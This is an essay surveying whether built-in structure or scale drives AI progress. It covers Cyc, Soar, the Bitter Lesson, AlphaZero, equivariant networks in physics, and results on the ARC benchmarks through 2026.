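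Douglas Lenat launched the Cyc project in 1984 to write down everything that people take for granted. Lenat (1995) gave examples of its contents, such as "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. So even a rule about cutting things in half needs a distinction between substances and objects, and someone has to decide how to classify borderline cases such as sandwiches.

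Cyc eventually found commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing after learning from an organisational chart that two people had sat next to each other years earlier. But Lenat had expected that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn by reading and run its own scientific experiments. In 1986 he estimated that this would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the project reached about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million without Cyc reaching that stage. Rules and assertions are not quite the same unit, but it is hard to argue that Cyc failed because Lenat's team did less work than he had planned.

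Cyc's history is weaker evidence against symbolic AI in general. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that few people outside the company adopted Cyc possibly because it was closed and proprietary. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) still saw its traceable reasoning as the missing half of a trustworthy AI and proposed combining it with a language model. They also describe how Cyc reasoned at usable speed in a very expressive logic, while most symbolic systems use a simpler one. If they are right, the bottleneck was entering the knowledge by hand.

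### Soar, which writes some of its own rules

In a cognitive architecture, designers fix the mechanisms of thought, such as memory systems and a decision procedure, while the contents can vary from task to task. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom built the first version of Soar, the best-known cognitive architecture, in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019).

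In one puzzle, the goal is to measure 1 litre using a 5-litre jug, a 3-litre jug and a tap. Soar's working memory stores the situation as triples of an object, an attribute and a value, such as "small jug, contents, 0". Rules in long-term memory propose operators, possible actions such as filling, emptying or pouring. If other rules rank one operator highest, Soar applies it and the cycle starts again.

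Both jugs start empty, and a beginner has no reason to prefer filling either one. In Soar, this is an impasse. Soar creates a substate, a separate workspace that records why it got stuck, and uses the same decision cycle there to try out the options. It may find that filling the small jug, pouring it into the large one, and doing both again leaves 1 litre in the small jug. Soar then stores a new rule, roughly "if both jugs are empty and the goal is 1 litre, fill the small one first". This process, called chunking, keeps Soar from getting stuck at the same point again.

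So a symbolic system can learn, but Soar can't learn the puzzle from nothing, because somebody has to supply the objects, the operators and the goal. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) notes that Soar agents come without general knowledge, which Cyc's staff spent decades typing in. Recent projects get this knowledge from language models instead. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language. In *CogRec* (2025), a system for making recommendations, Soar queries a language model when it reaches an impasse, and chunking turns the response into a permanent rule.

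### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) made the best-known case against building human knowledge into AI systems in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep making this mistake because they plan on the timescale of a research project. Available computing power is roughly fixed over a few years, so the obvious way to improve a system is to add what people know about the problem. But computing becomes vastly cheaper over a few decades, and methods that can use more of it overtake the ones that relied on human knowledge.

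Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave four cases. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go programs also succeeded through search 20 years later, with the addition of learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features with trained networks.

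He drew two conclusions from these. The first was that search and learning are the methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows. The second was that the contents of minds are so complex that designers should stop trying to build them in, including simple ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". He thought they should build in only the methods that discover such things.

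Sutton's argument generalizes from historical cases that he chose, all of which have a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or transcribing a word correctly. He also granted that human knowledge always helps at first, so his lesson makes a testable prediction that a system with built-in knowledge will start ahead but lose its lead as computing power grows.

### What AlphaGo's successors kept

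Go is the best case to look at closely, because DeepMind removed human knowledge from its programs one piece at a time.

| Program | What people supplied | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Expert games, hand-made board features, the rules | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | The rules and the board's symmetries | Yes |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The rules | Yes |
| MuZero (2019) | The legal moves in the current position and the results of games | Yes |

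AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from about 160,000 human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its inputs included features that Go players would recognise, such as how many free points surround a group of stones. AlphaGo Zero received only the positions of the stones, started from random play, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero used almost the same method for chess, shogi and Go, and no longer exploited the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated.

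The search changed much less. In AlphaZero, a network looks at a position and gives a probability *P* for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program then explores a tree of possible continuations. At each position *s* it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where *Q* is the average result so far of trying that move, *N*(*s*) and *N*(*s*,*a*) count visits to the position and the move, and *c* sets how adventurous the search is. Promising or neglected moves therefore get more attention. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages on the way back up. After hundreds of these passes it plays one of the moves it visited most. Training then adjusts the network to predict what the search chose and who won, so the network gradually absorbs what the search found.

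MuZero replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model, which takes an internal description of the position and a move and produces the next internal description. The model was trained to predict rewards, results and good moves, but not to reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and also mastered Atari video games. People designed the system to have a world model and a planner that uses it, and training supplied the model's contents.

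AlphaGo Zero was much stronger when it used its planner to search ahead. DeepMind measured its strength on the Elo scale, also used in chess, where a 400-point lead means about ten-to-one odds of winning. The network alone, playing the move it rated highest, had a rating of 3,055. With search, the rating was 5,185.

Sutton can accept all of this, since he names search as one of the two methods that scale. But a planner is also one of the main parts that advocates of explicit structure want to add to language models. *The Bitter Lesson* is strong evidence against hand-coding expert knowledge, but much weaker evidence against designing the mechanisms that acquire or use it. Board games also make search look more effective than it might be elsewhere, since the moves are discrete and every game ends with a clear result.

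### Every network has something built in

Computer vision raises the same difficulty. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it detects a cat's ear in the corner the same way it detects one in the middle. People built this symmetry into the network. Sutton mentions that modern vision networks use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", but a few lines later he lists symmetries among the things people should not build in.

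He could reply that researchers were about to discard convolution too. In 2020 a Google team trained transformers without convolution to classify images. They did somewhat worse than convolutional networks when trained on the 1.3 million images of the standard ImageNet collection, but better when trained on 300 million. These results fit his prediction well.

But the transformer's limited structure also builds in an assumption. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, show that attention is a form of message passing on a graph in which every item connects to every other. Without position labels, shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. The useful question is therefore which built-in structures keep their advantage as systems grow, and researchers can measure this.

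### Constants, exponents and floors

The measurements rest on scaling laws. For many kinds of network, the error on new data, called the loss, falls smoothly as training compute *C* grows:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + \frac{F}{C^{\gamma}}$$

Here *F* is a constant, the exponent γ sets how quickly results improve with extra compute, and *L*∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below.

If a structured model's loss is *C*^−0.10 and a generic model's is 2*C*^−0.20, both with a floor of zero, the losses are equal when *C*^0.10 = 2, so *C* = 2^10 = 1,024.

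| Compute *C* | Structured model | Generic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

This is the bitter lesson as a table. Anyone who stopped at *C* = 32 would conclude that structure wins.

The result depends on the exponents being different. If the generic model's loss were 2*C*^−0.10, it would stay twice the structured model's at any given amount of compute, and the structure would have changed only the constant. That constant would still matter, because with an exponent this small the generic model would need 1,024 times as much compute to match the structured one. If the structured model had the larger exponent, its lead would grow with scale, the opposite of what Sutton expects.

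These curves are hard to fit reliably. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for high-energy physicists, notes that the first large study of language models found that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73, where *C* is the compute budget, while a later one found *C*^0.5. Researchers traced the difference to how the first study counted parameters and how evenly it tuned its runs. A fair comparison of architectures fixes only the compute budget and uses the best model size, amount of data and training settings for each.

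### Does built-in symmetry survive scale?

Physics offers unusually clean tests, because its symmetries are exact and people already know them. If you rotate a molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network that guarantees this is called equivariant. For a transformation *g*, it satisfies

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

Ordinary networks don't satisfy this. Lippmann and Hamprecht give the example of a common non-linear step that replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged, but if you first rotate the vector by 180 degrees, to (−1, −1), it becomes (0, 0). An unconstrained network has to learn from examples that orientation is irrelevant.

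Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict how solid objects move and collide. Over a thousandfold range of compute, the equivariant model's loss was lower by a factor of about two. The fitted scaling exponents were 0.268 for the ordinary model and 0.236 for the equivariant one, with overlapping uncertainties, so the structure seems to have changed mainly the constant factor. With these exponents, halving the loss takes roughly 13 to 19 times the compute. Some of the equivariant model's advantage may vanish in practice, because two models with the same theoretical amount of computation could differ tenfold in training time, and equivariant networks use current chips less efficiently. Taken at face value, the fitted exponents imply that the ordinary transformer would catch up at around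 10^27 operations, a hundred million times the largest run in the study. That estimate is unreliable, but it shows how far away a crossing can be when the exponents are close.

One result of the same experiment favoured Sutton. The equivariant model did much better when training data was scarce, but the ordinary transformer closed this gap when trained for long enough on randomly rotated copies of the data. Brehmer and colleagues also point to prominent protein-folding models whose developers chose ordinary architectures and trained them on rotated data.

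In October 2025 a larger effect appeared. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of molecules and the force on each atom, a job that otherwise requires expensive quantum calculations. They used 34 million training examples, showed each one once, and compared four designs in which atoms pass messages to their neighbours:

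| Design | Compute exponent | Data exponent | Model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| EGNN: tracks directions as vectors | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| GemNet-OC: uses distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| eSEN: uses more detailed geometric quantities | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The unconstrained network needs about 130 times as much compute to halve its loss, while eSEN needs less than 6 times as much. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same ranking when they measured hours on identical chips, so the ranking doesn't depend on measuring compute as a theoretical count of operations.

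They also tried to teach the network the symmetry instead of building it in. Adding a penalty for inconsistent predictions on five rotated copies of each molecule left the compute exponent unchanged, and training took about six times as much compute. In a separate test with only 1% of the data, training on rotated copies stopped the unconstrained network from memorising its examples, but its exponent stayed at 0.14 and eSEN's lead kept growing.

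This is the best evidence against a strong reading of the bitter lesson, but an important weakness is that the designs differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC handles only quantities that don't change under rotation, yet it scales better than EGNN, which handles vectors. This is probably because GemNet-OC's messages take in four atoms at a time, so a richer description of chemistry may explain part of its advantage. A cleaner comparison came from within eSEN, where allowing finer geometric detail also improved the exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out ordinary transformers, the competitor that most interests people who believe in scaling, which were unstable in their setup. Every model also had to fit on a single chip with 40 gigabytes of memory.

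### When the symmetry is beside the point

Particle physicists have compared transformers directly. At the Large Hadron Collider, collisions produce jets, which are sprays of particles, and a network has to work out what kind of particle started each one. The relevant symmetry comes from special relativity, where the laws of physics look the same to observers who are rotated or moving at a steady speed relative to each other. Favaro, Plehn and colleagues (2026), in *Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers*, tested a plain transformer against several that build in some version of this symmetry, on three datasets of around 100 million jets. They varied the size of the network rather than total compute, so their exponents are not comparable with those for molecules. L-GATr-slim was the strongest equivariant design overall:

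| Dataset | Plain: exponent | Plain: floor | L-GATr-slim: exponent | L-GATr-slim: floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLASTop (only particles' energies and momenta) | 0.39 | 0.2335 | 0.42 | 0.2196 |
| JetClass (adds particle types and track positions) | 0.70 | 0.4030 | 0.55 | 0.3706 |
| JetSet (adds many detector measurements) | 0.50 | 0.4203 | 0.46 | 0.4198 |

On JetClass the plain transformer has the larger exponent, so it improves faster, but it approaches a worse final result, or floor. Structure can therefore change the floor as well as the constant or the exponent, and comparing exponents alone can make the worse model look better.

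The advantage almost disappears on JetSet. The task there depends on how far particle tracks lie from the collision point, and the networks take those distances as plain numbers, without applying the symmetry to them. Even where the symmetry helped, the designers had to let the networks learn exceptions to it, because the collider's beam and detector break it. The plain transformer was also the best choice on ATLASTop and JetClass when the network had to process each jet in less than a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

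The floors are extrapolations and should be treated with some caution. *How to scale your HEP ML models* used a dataset of 11 billion jets for a task like JetSet's, and its curve followed a reliable power law only after a few hundred million jets. The same study found that giving a network richer measurements lowered its loss, as a better constant would, but hardly changed the exponent.

### How much data is a symmetry worth?

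Some theory predicts that if a problem looks the same under *n* rotations, a network with this symmetry built in should need about *n* times fewer examples. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested this by training networks to sort points on a flat ring into alternating petals. With *n* petals, rotating the picture by 1/*n* of a turn leaves it unchanged. The symmetric network averaged its answers over all *n* rotations, while the ordinary one had the same number of parameters but did no averaging.

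At *n* = 12, the symmetric network reached 80% accuracy with 400 examples, while the ordinary one needed 6,400, or 16 times as many. The theory predicts 12 times as many. The trend across different values of *n* is much less certain. Adly estimates its slope at 1.28, against a predicted 1, but the more careful confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 1.72, which includes no benefit. A rerun with more finely spaced amounts of data gave a slope of −0.82 and an even wider interval. The 16-fold difference is therefore best read as a single striking result on a toy problem.

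Adly got a firmer result from a control, a network that averaged over the same number of rotations but through the wrong angle. It did clearly worse than the network with the right symmetry and probably worse than the one with no built-in symmetry, though the data can't establish the second comparison. So the benefit comes from the assumption being true, not just from having a constraint. Adly also found that training the ordinary network on rotated examples was not enough to match the symmetric network. When its answers were also averaged over rotations at test time, it matched exactly, because in this simple setup the two networks were then doing the same computation.

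### A gap that closes slowly

Patel and Soltanalian (2026), in *The Structure Gap*, treat the question mathematically. In their main example, a device mixes an unknown signal in a known way and adds noise, giving *m* measurements. An engineer who knows how the device mixes signals can recover the original with the lowest possible average error, *E*. A learner sees only *N* examples of measurements with the right answers and fits the best linear rule. Its average error is

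$$E\left(1 + \frac{m}{N - m - 1}\right)$$

With 32 measurements and 64 examples, the learner's error is about double the engineer's. With 3,233 examples, it is 1% higher than the engineer's. The learner never catches up, which is Patel and Soltanalian's point, but Sutton would accept a gap this small.

Their other, harsher bound applies to a problem with *M* equally common cases, where the answer to each is an arbitrary yes or no. After *N* random examples, any learner must expect an error of at least ½(1 − 1/*M*)^*N* on the hardest version of the problem. After 5,000 examples, this minimum is 0.3% if there are 1,000 cases, but almost 50%, about the same as guessing, if there are a million. The bound depends on the assumption that one case reveals nothing about another. Real problems usually have some regularity, and a learner that finds it can do better than the bound.

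Patel and Soltanalian also trained networks to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph of 8 nodes, then tested them on graphs of 24 nodes. The accuracy of a fully connected network, which makes no assumptions about graphs, fell from 97.8% to 73.1%. The accuracy of a network that passes messages along the graph's connections fell only from almost 100% to 95.5%, and a standard search algorithm is always right. This clearly demonstrates the benefit of structure, but only against the weakest alternative. Patel and Soltanalian count convolution, message passing and the use of software tools as structure. By that standard, a language model that writes and runs the search algorithm is structured too, and hardly anyone in the dispute defends unstructured systems.

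### Language models against specialists

A general language model can also take on a specialised network's task if someone converts the data to text. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series and proteins. Language models were competitive when there were few examples, and on symbolic tasks and databases with written descriptions. The review found no evidence that they replace specialised networks in general.

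In one case, a team removed the language model from three well-known systems for forecasting time series, and the much smaller systems that remained did as well or better. In another, a team changed only the wording used to describe a graph, and accuracy changed by 5 to 62 percentage points depending on the task. If a system had captured the graph's structure, the wording should not affect its accuracy. Rezaee also noticed that researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry had each tried text first and then added a structural component back in. He concludes that specialisation has moved to another part of the system rather than disappeared.

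One person screened the papers, and many of the tested models are older than those of late 2026. He also defines replacement strictly. If a language model writes code that does the structural work, he counts that as directing a specialist, not replacing one. That is reasonable when the question is what a network computes, but an employer who uses OpenAI's definition of AGI would count the finished work.

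### From molecules to general intelligence

The results on molecules and jets refute the idea that built-in structure always loses its advantage as compute grows, at least over the range people have tested. They are much weaker evidence about general intelligence.

Physicists knew the symmetries before they built the networks. They could state each one in a line, and they knew either that it held or what broke it. Nobody has a comparable list for understanding a joke, managing a project or choosing a research topic, and Cyc showed how hard it is to write one. Labeling a molecule can require a quantum calculation that takes a lot of computing, so needing fewer examples is valuable, while language models learn from text that people have already written. Brehmer and colleagues also worked at a much smaller scale, stopping at 10^19 operations. By their account, the largest language models of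 2024 used about a million times as many. Finally, a force field is built for one task, while a general system would need different assumptions for molecules, maps and contracts, and a way to choose between them.

The closest thing language has to a symmetry is swapping words of the same kind. In Lake and Baroni's puzzles with coloured circles, exchanging the meanings of "dax" and "wif" should exchange red and green in the answer and change nothing else, which is the equation for equivariance. Shuffling the meanings during training, like training on rotated molecules, taught this imperfectly, since accuracy still depended on which word went with which colour. A network with the swap built in could not have failed in that way. But the symmetry is exact only because the puzzle was designed that way. In English, "the surgeon operated on the child" is still grammatical if the nouns are swapped,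 but a model that assigned both sentences the same probability would be worse at English.

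## One set of puzzles, three kinds of system: the ARC tests (2019 to 2026)

The grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 have unusually exact symmetries, though not quite as exact as a molecule's. Rotating every grid in a puzzle, or swapping red and green throughout, produces another fair puzzle of about the same difficulty. But each puzzle has its own rule, so designers can't build the answers into a system beforehand. Hand-written symbolic programs, small networks trained from scratch and large language models have all taken Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), or one of its two successors, so the tests offer one of the few direct comparisons between them.

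### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the puzzles, Chollet turned his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills into a formula. Leaving out the weights he puts on different tasks, the credit for mastering a task is proportional to

$$\frac{D}{P + E}$$

All three quantities compare the lengths of programs. *D*, the difficulty, is the share of the shortest adequate solution that the training examples don't supply. *P*, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contained from the start, and *E*, for experience, measures the relevant information it gains as it learns. If two systems master the same task and one needed twice as much *P* + *E* as the other, the one that needed more gets half the credit.

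Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet instead designed a test meant to keep *P* and *E* small for everyone. The puzzles assume only "core knowledge" that nearly all people share, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and each puzzle usually has only a few examples.

Here is a tiny puzzle in ARC's format. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is black. Grids in the actual tests can be as large as 30 × 30.

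```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
1 1 0    0 0 0     0 2 0    0 0 0     0 0 3    ? ? ?
0 0 0 →  1 1 0     2 2 0 →  0 2 0     0 0 3 →  ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    2 2 0     0 0 0    ? ? ?
```

"Everything falls to the bottom" fits example 2 but not example 1, where the bar stops halfway. "Everything moves down one row" fits both, so the answer has a blank top row and a 3 at the right of each lower row. Colour 3 appears in neither example, yet people apply the rule to it without hesitation. In doing so, they generalise from specific examples to a variable, which Marcus's copying network could not do.

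### Why Chollet wanted program search

ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests and a yearly contest, argued against deep learning in October 2024. It said that deep learning improves by adding examples, which in effect means memorising answers and situations, and that memorising can't prepare a system for puzzles whose rules are all new. Chollet thinks a language model can retrieve or blend the vast number of patterns it learned from its training text, but that a new puzzle requires a new program, put together while solving it.

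Chollet therefore advised entrants to begin with a domain-specific language, a small programming language that can express the solution to any ARC puzzle, according to *Program Synthesis using Inductive Logic Programming for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2024). A search then looks for a program in that language that turns every example input into its output. This is difficult because the number of candidates grows so quickly with program length. With 20 operations, there are 8,000 programs of three steps and more than 25 billion of eight, so Chollet wanted a neural network to guide the search.

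The early results fit his view. A brute-force search over hand-written grid operations won the first public contest in 2020 with about 20%, while GPT-3 scored zero. But a custom language doesn't guarantee a high score. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2026) describes a system with a custom language built around objects, which solved 3.5% of the original evaluation puzzles.

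Language models turned out to be good at proposing programs. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write thousands of candidate programs per puzzle, then ran and refined them. This method scored 43% and cost $40,000, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. That year's contest winner scored 53.5%, and another team scored 55.5% but did not publish its code. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version of the test, credits the rise in scores to test-time adaptation, in which a system either searches for a solution or continues training while it works on the puzzle.

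Ouellette (2025) compared these two routes in a controlled experiment on new combinations of known operations. Program search guided by the results of running its partial programs did best. The extra training seemed mainly to bring out unused knowledge already in the language model. The results support Chollet's claim about combining operations, though only in a small artificial setting.

### What o3 changed

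In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained o3 to write a long chain of thought before answering. Models that answer immediately still did badly on the same puzzles in March 2026, so Chollet was right about the language models he had in mind, but he was wrong if he meant that such a network would need a separate search program.

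Chollet suggested that o3 was searching for programs, written in ordinary language as chains of thought. A similar method can work. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes replacing Python programs with English instructions. A language model drafts 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle, revises the five best, and then pools those to write five more. This scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, while a rival system that evolved Python programs scored 26.0% at about an eighth of the cost. But if any written reasoning counts as program search, then saying that AI needs program search no longer implies that designers should add anything.

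ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It removed puzzles that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each puzzle. The launch announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes, put pure language models at 0% and reasoning systems in single digits, although at least two people had solved every puzzle within two attempts. Progress was then quick:

- The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Entries have to run offline on limited hardware.
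- By December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and the start-up Poetiq had reached 54% at $30 with a refinement program wrapped around a language model, as ARC Prize (2025) reported.
- In July 2026 the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% at $0.04 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. It also got 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.02, about a thousandth of the first estimate for o3's cheaper setting.
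- Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25%, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports.

Chen's result came from puzzles that no outsider had seen, on a system without internet access, so leaked answers can't easily explain it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 87.22%. In that entry, several agents running on an open language model write and test transformation programs in separate workspaces, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. The entry still uses Chollet's program search, but a language model writes the programs instead of the system searching through operations that people chose for grids.

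### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the still puzzles with small games. A player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and a list of legal actions, but gets no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). To get full marks, a player must complete every level in no more actions than a human newcomer needs.

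The best model at launch scored 0.51%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better that spring, with 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Six months after launch a model had nearly perfect marks. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-harness scores that ARC Prize and Faisal report:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider's adapter |
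|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 98.5% | 94.2% | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the adapter also carries forward its hidden reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6's 7.8% with the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness and GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise in two months. Astra's run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the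 standard run.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Counting actions is a narrower measure of efficiency than Chollet's definition, because it covers only experience inside the game. Chollet's *E* also includes everything the model absorbed in training, which nobody has measured.

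Astra's notes are directly relevant to the dispute over symbols because Astra tracked one game in its own shorthand, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a planned change to a coloured mechanism. Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebraic notation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic world models, but added that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

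He has a point that symbols are useful, but no one designed Astra's notation. It is readable, unlike most learned structure, yet it appeared only when a trained model was given an unfamiliar game. So the result supports the claim that good reasoning uses symbols, but counts against the claim that people have to supply them. ARC-AGI-3 can add little more to the argument, because its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize itself does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI.

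### Small networks that revise their answers

Other researchers tried to solve ARC with very little training data. In June 2025 the company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million adjustable numbers, compared with billions in a typical language model. Its designers based its structure on the brain, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for detail that pass information back and forth. The network produces an answer, feeds its internal state back in and tries again, up to 16 times. During training it gets a correction after every attempt.

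HRM scored about 40% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 32% on hidden ones. The two-speed design attracted most of the attention, so ARC Prize removed parts of the system one at a time. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. The outer loop mattered far more, since training with repeated corrections raised accuracy from 19% to 39%. Most of the performance came from training on the examples that accompany the test puzzles, and practice on other puzzles contributed little.

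Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau took the hint and removed the hierarchy. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million adjustable numbers and a single network *f* with two layers. It holds the question *x*, a current answer *y* and a scratchpad *z*, and repeats two steps:

$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z)\ \text{(six times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z)\ \text{(once)}$$

TRM scored about 45% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *Less is More*, the paper that introduced TRM, won ARC Prize's first-place paper award for 2025.

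Jolicoeur-Martineau ran her own ablations, mostly on very hard sudokus. The full model solved 87.4% of them. Using two separate networks, as HRM does, lowered this to 82.4%, and using four layers with fewer repetitions lowered it to 79.5%. Training only through the last step of the loop, as HRM also does, rather than through a whole cycle caused by far the largest drop, to 56.5%. Replacing attention with fixed connections between cells helped on sudoku, whose grid is always 9 × 9, but cut the ARC-AGI-1 score from about 45% to 30%. The best built-in structure therefore depended on the puzzle, even among these grid tasks.

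It isn't clear that ARC needs the loop either. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small, fairly ordinary transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It matched HRM and TRM on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got 7% on ARC-AGI-2. All three systems train at test time on the examples from the puzzles they have to solve, and learn a label for each puzzle. They are better described as ways to fit a few hundred puzzles at once with little compute than as general reasoners, since a new puzzle requires more training.

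### AlexNot: a search for short programs

AlexNot, which Nicky Case and Nora Danger released in 2026, contains no neural network at all. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a system that looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. The standard way to make this precise is to add up two lengths:

$$\text{total} = \text{length of the program} + \text{length of the corrections it needs}$$

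The puzzle above shows why this works. Suppose a language has 20 operations, so that naming one takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. Moving everything down one row also needs a direction and a distance, at 2 bits each. Correcting a wrong cell means giving its position among 18 output cells and its colour out of ten, about 7.5 bits. (AlexNot's own language and costs differ, but the trade-off is the same.)

| Candidate explanation | Program | Corrections | Total |
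|---|---|---|---|
| Move everything down one row | 8.3 bits | 0 | 8.3 bits |
| Drop everything to the bottom | 4.3 bits | 30 bits (four wrong cells) | 34.3 bits |
| No rule, just list the output cells | 0 | 59.8 bits | 59.8 bits |

Memorising the examples takes many bits, and so does correcting a simple rule that gets them wrong. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the correct rule is 2²⁶ (about 67 million) times as probable as "drop everything". AlexNot similarly keeps a range of weighted answers, which is useful because an ARC entrant gets two guesses.

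AlexNot finds short programs with an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates, makes small changes to the better ones, scores the results and repeats. Random changes would waste most of the effort, so pattern-matchers for core knowledge guide the search. A matcher might detect that every output has as many coloured cells as its input, which makes a movement more likely than a recolouring. People can read every program the system tries.

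AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%), using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger call this on par with the top three private scores of 2025, the third of which was 12.64%, and over 5,000 times cheaper. The cost comparison is fair enough, but the scores come from different sets of puzzles. Anyone can study the public puzzles while building a system, whereas contest entries are tested on private ones they haven't seen. AlexNot would probably score lower on the private set. HRM's score fell by about a fifth from the public to the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% (coincidentally the same as AlexNot) on the public ARC-AGI-3 games but 7.78% on the semi-private ones.

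| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4% | Semi-private | $0.04 |
| TRM | 7.8% | Public | about $2.10 |
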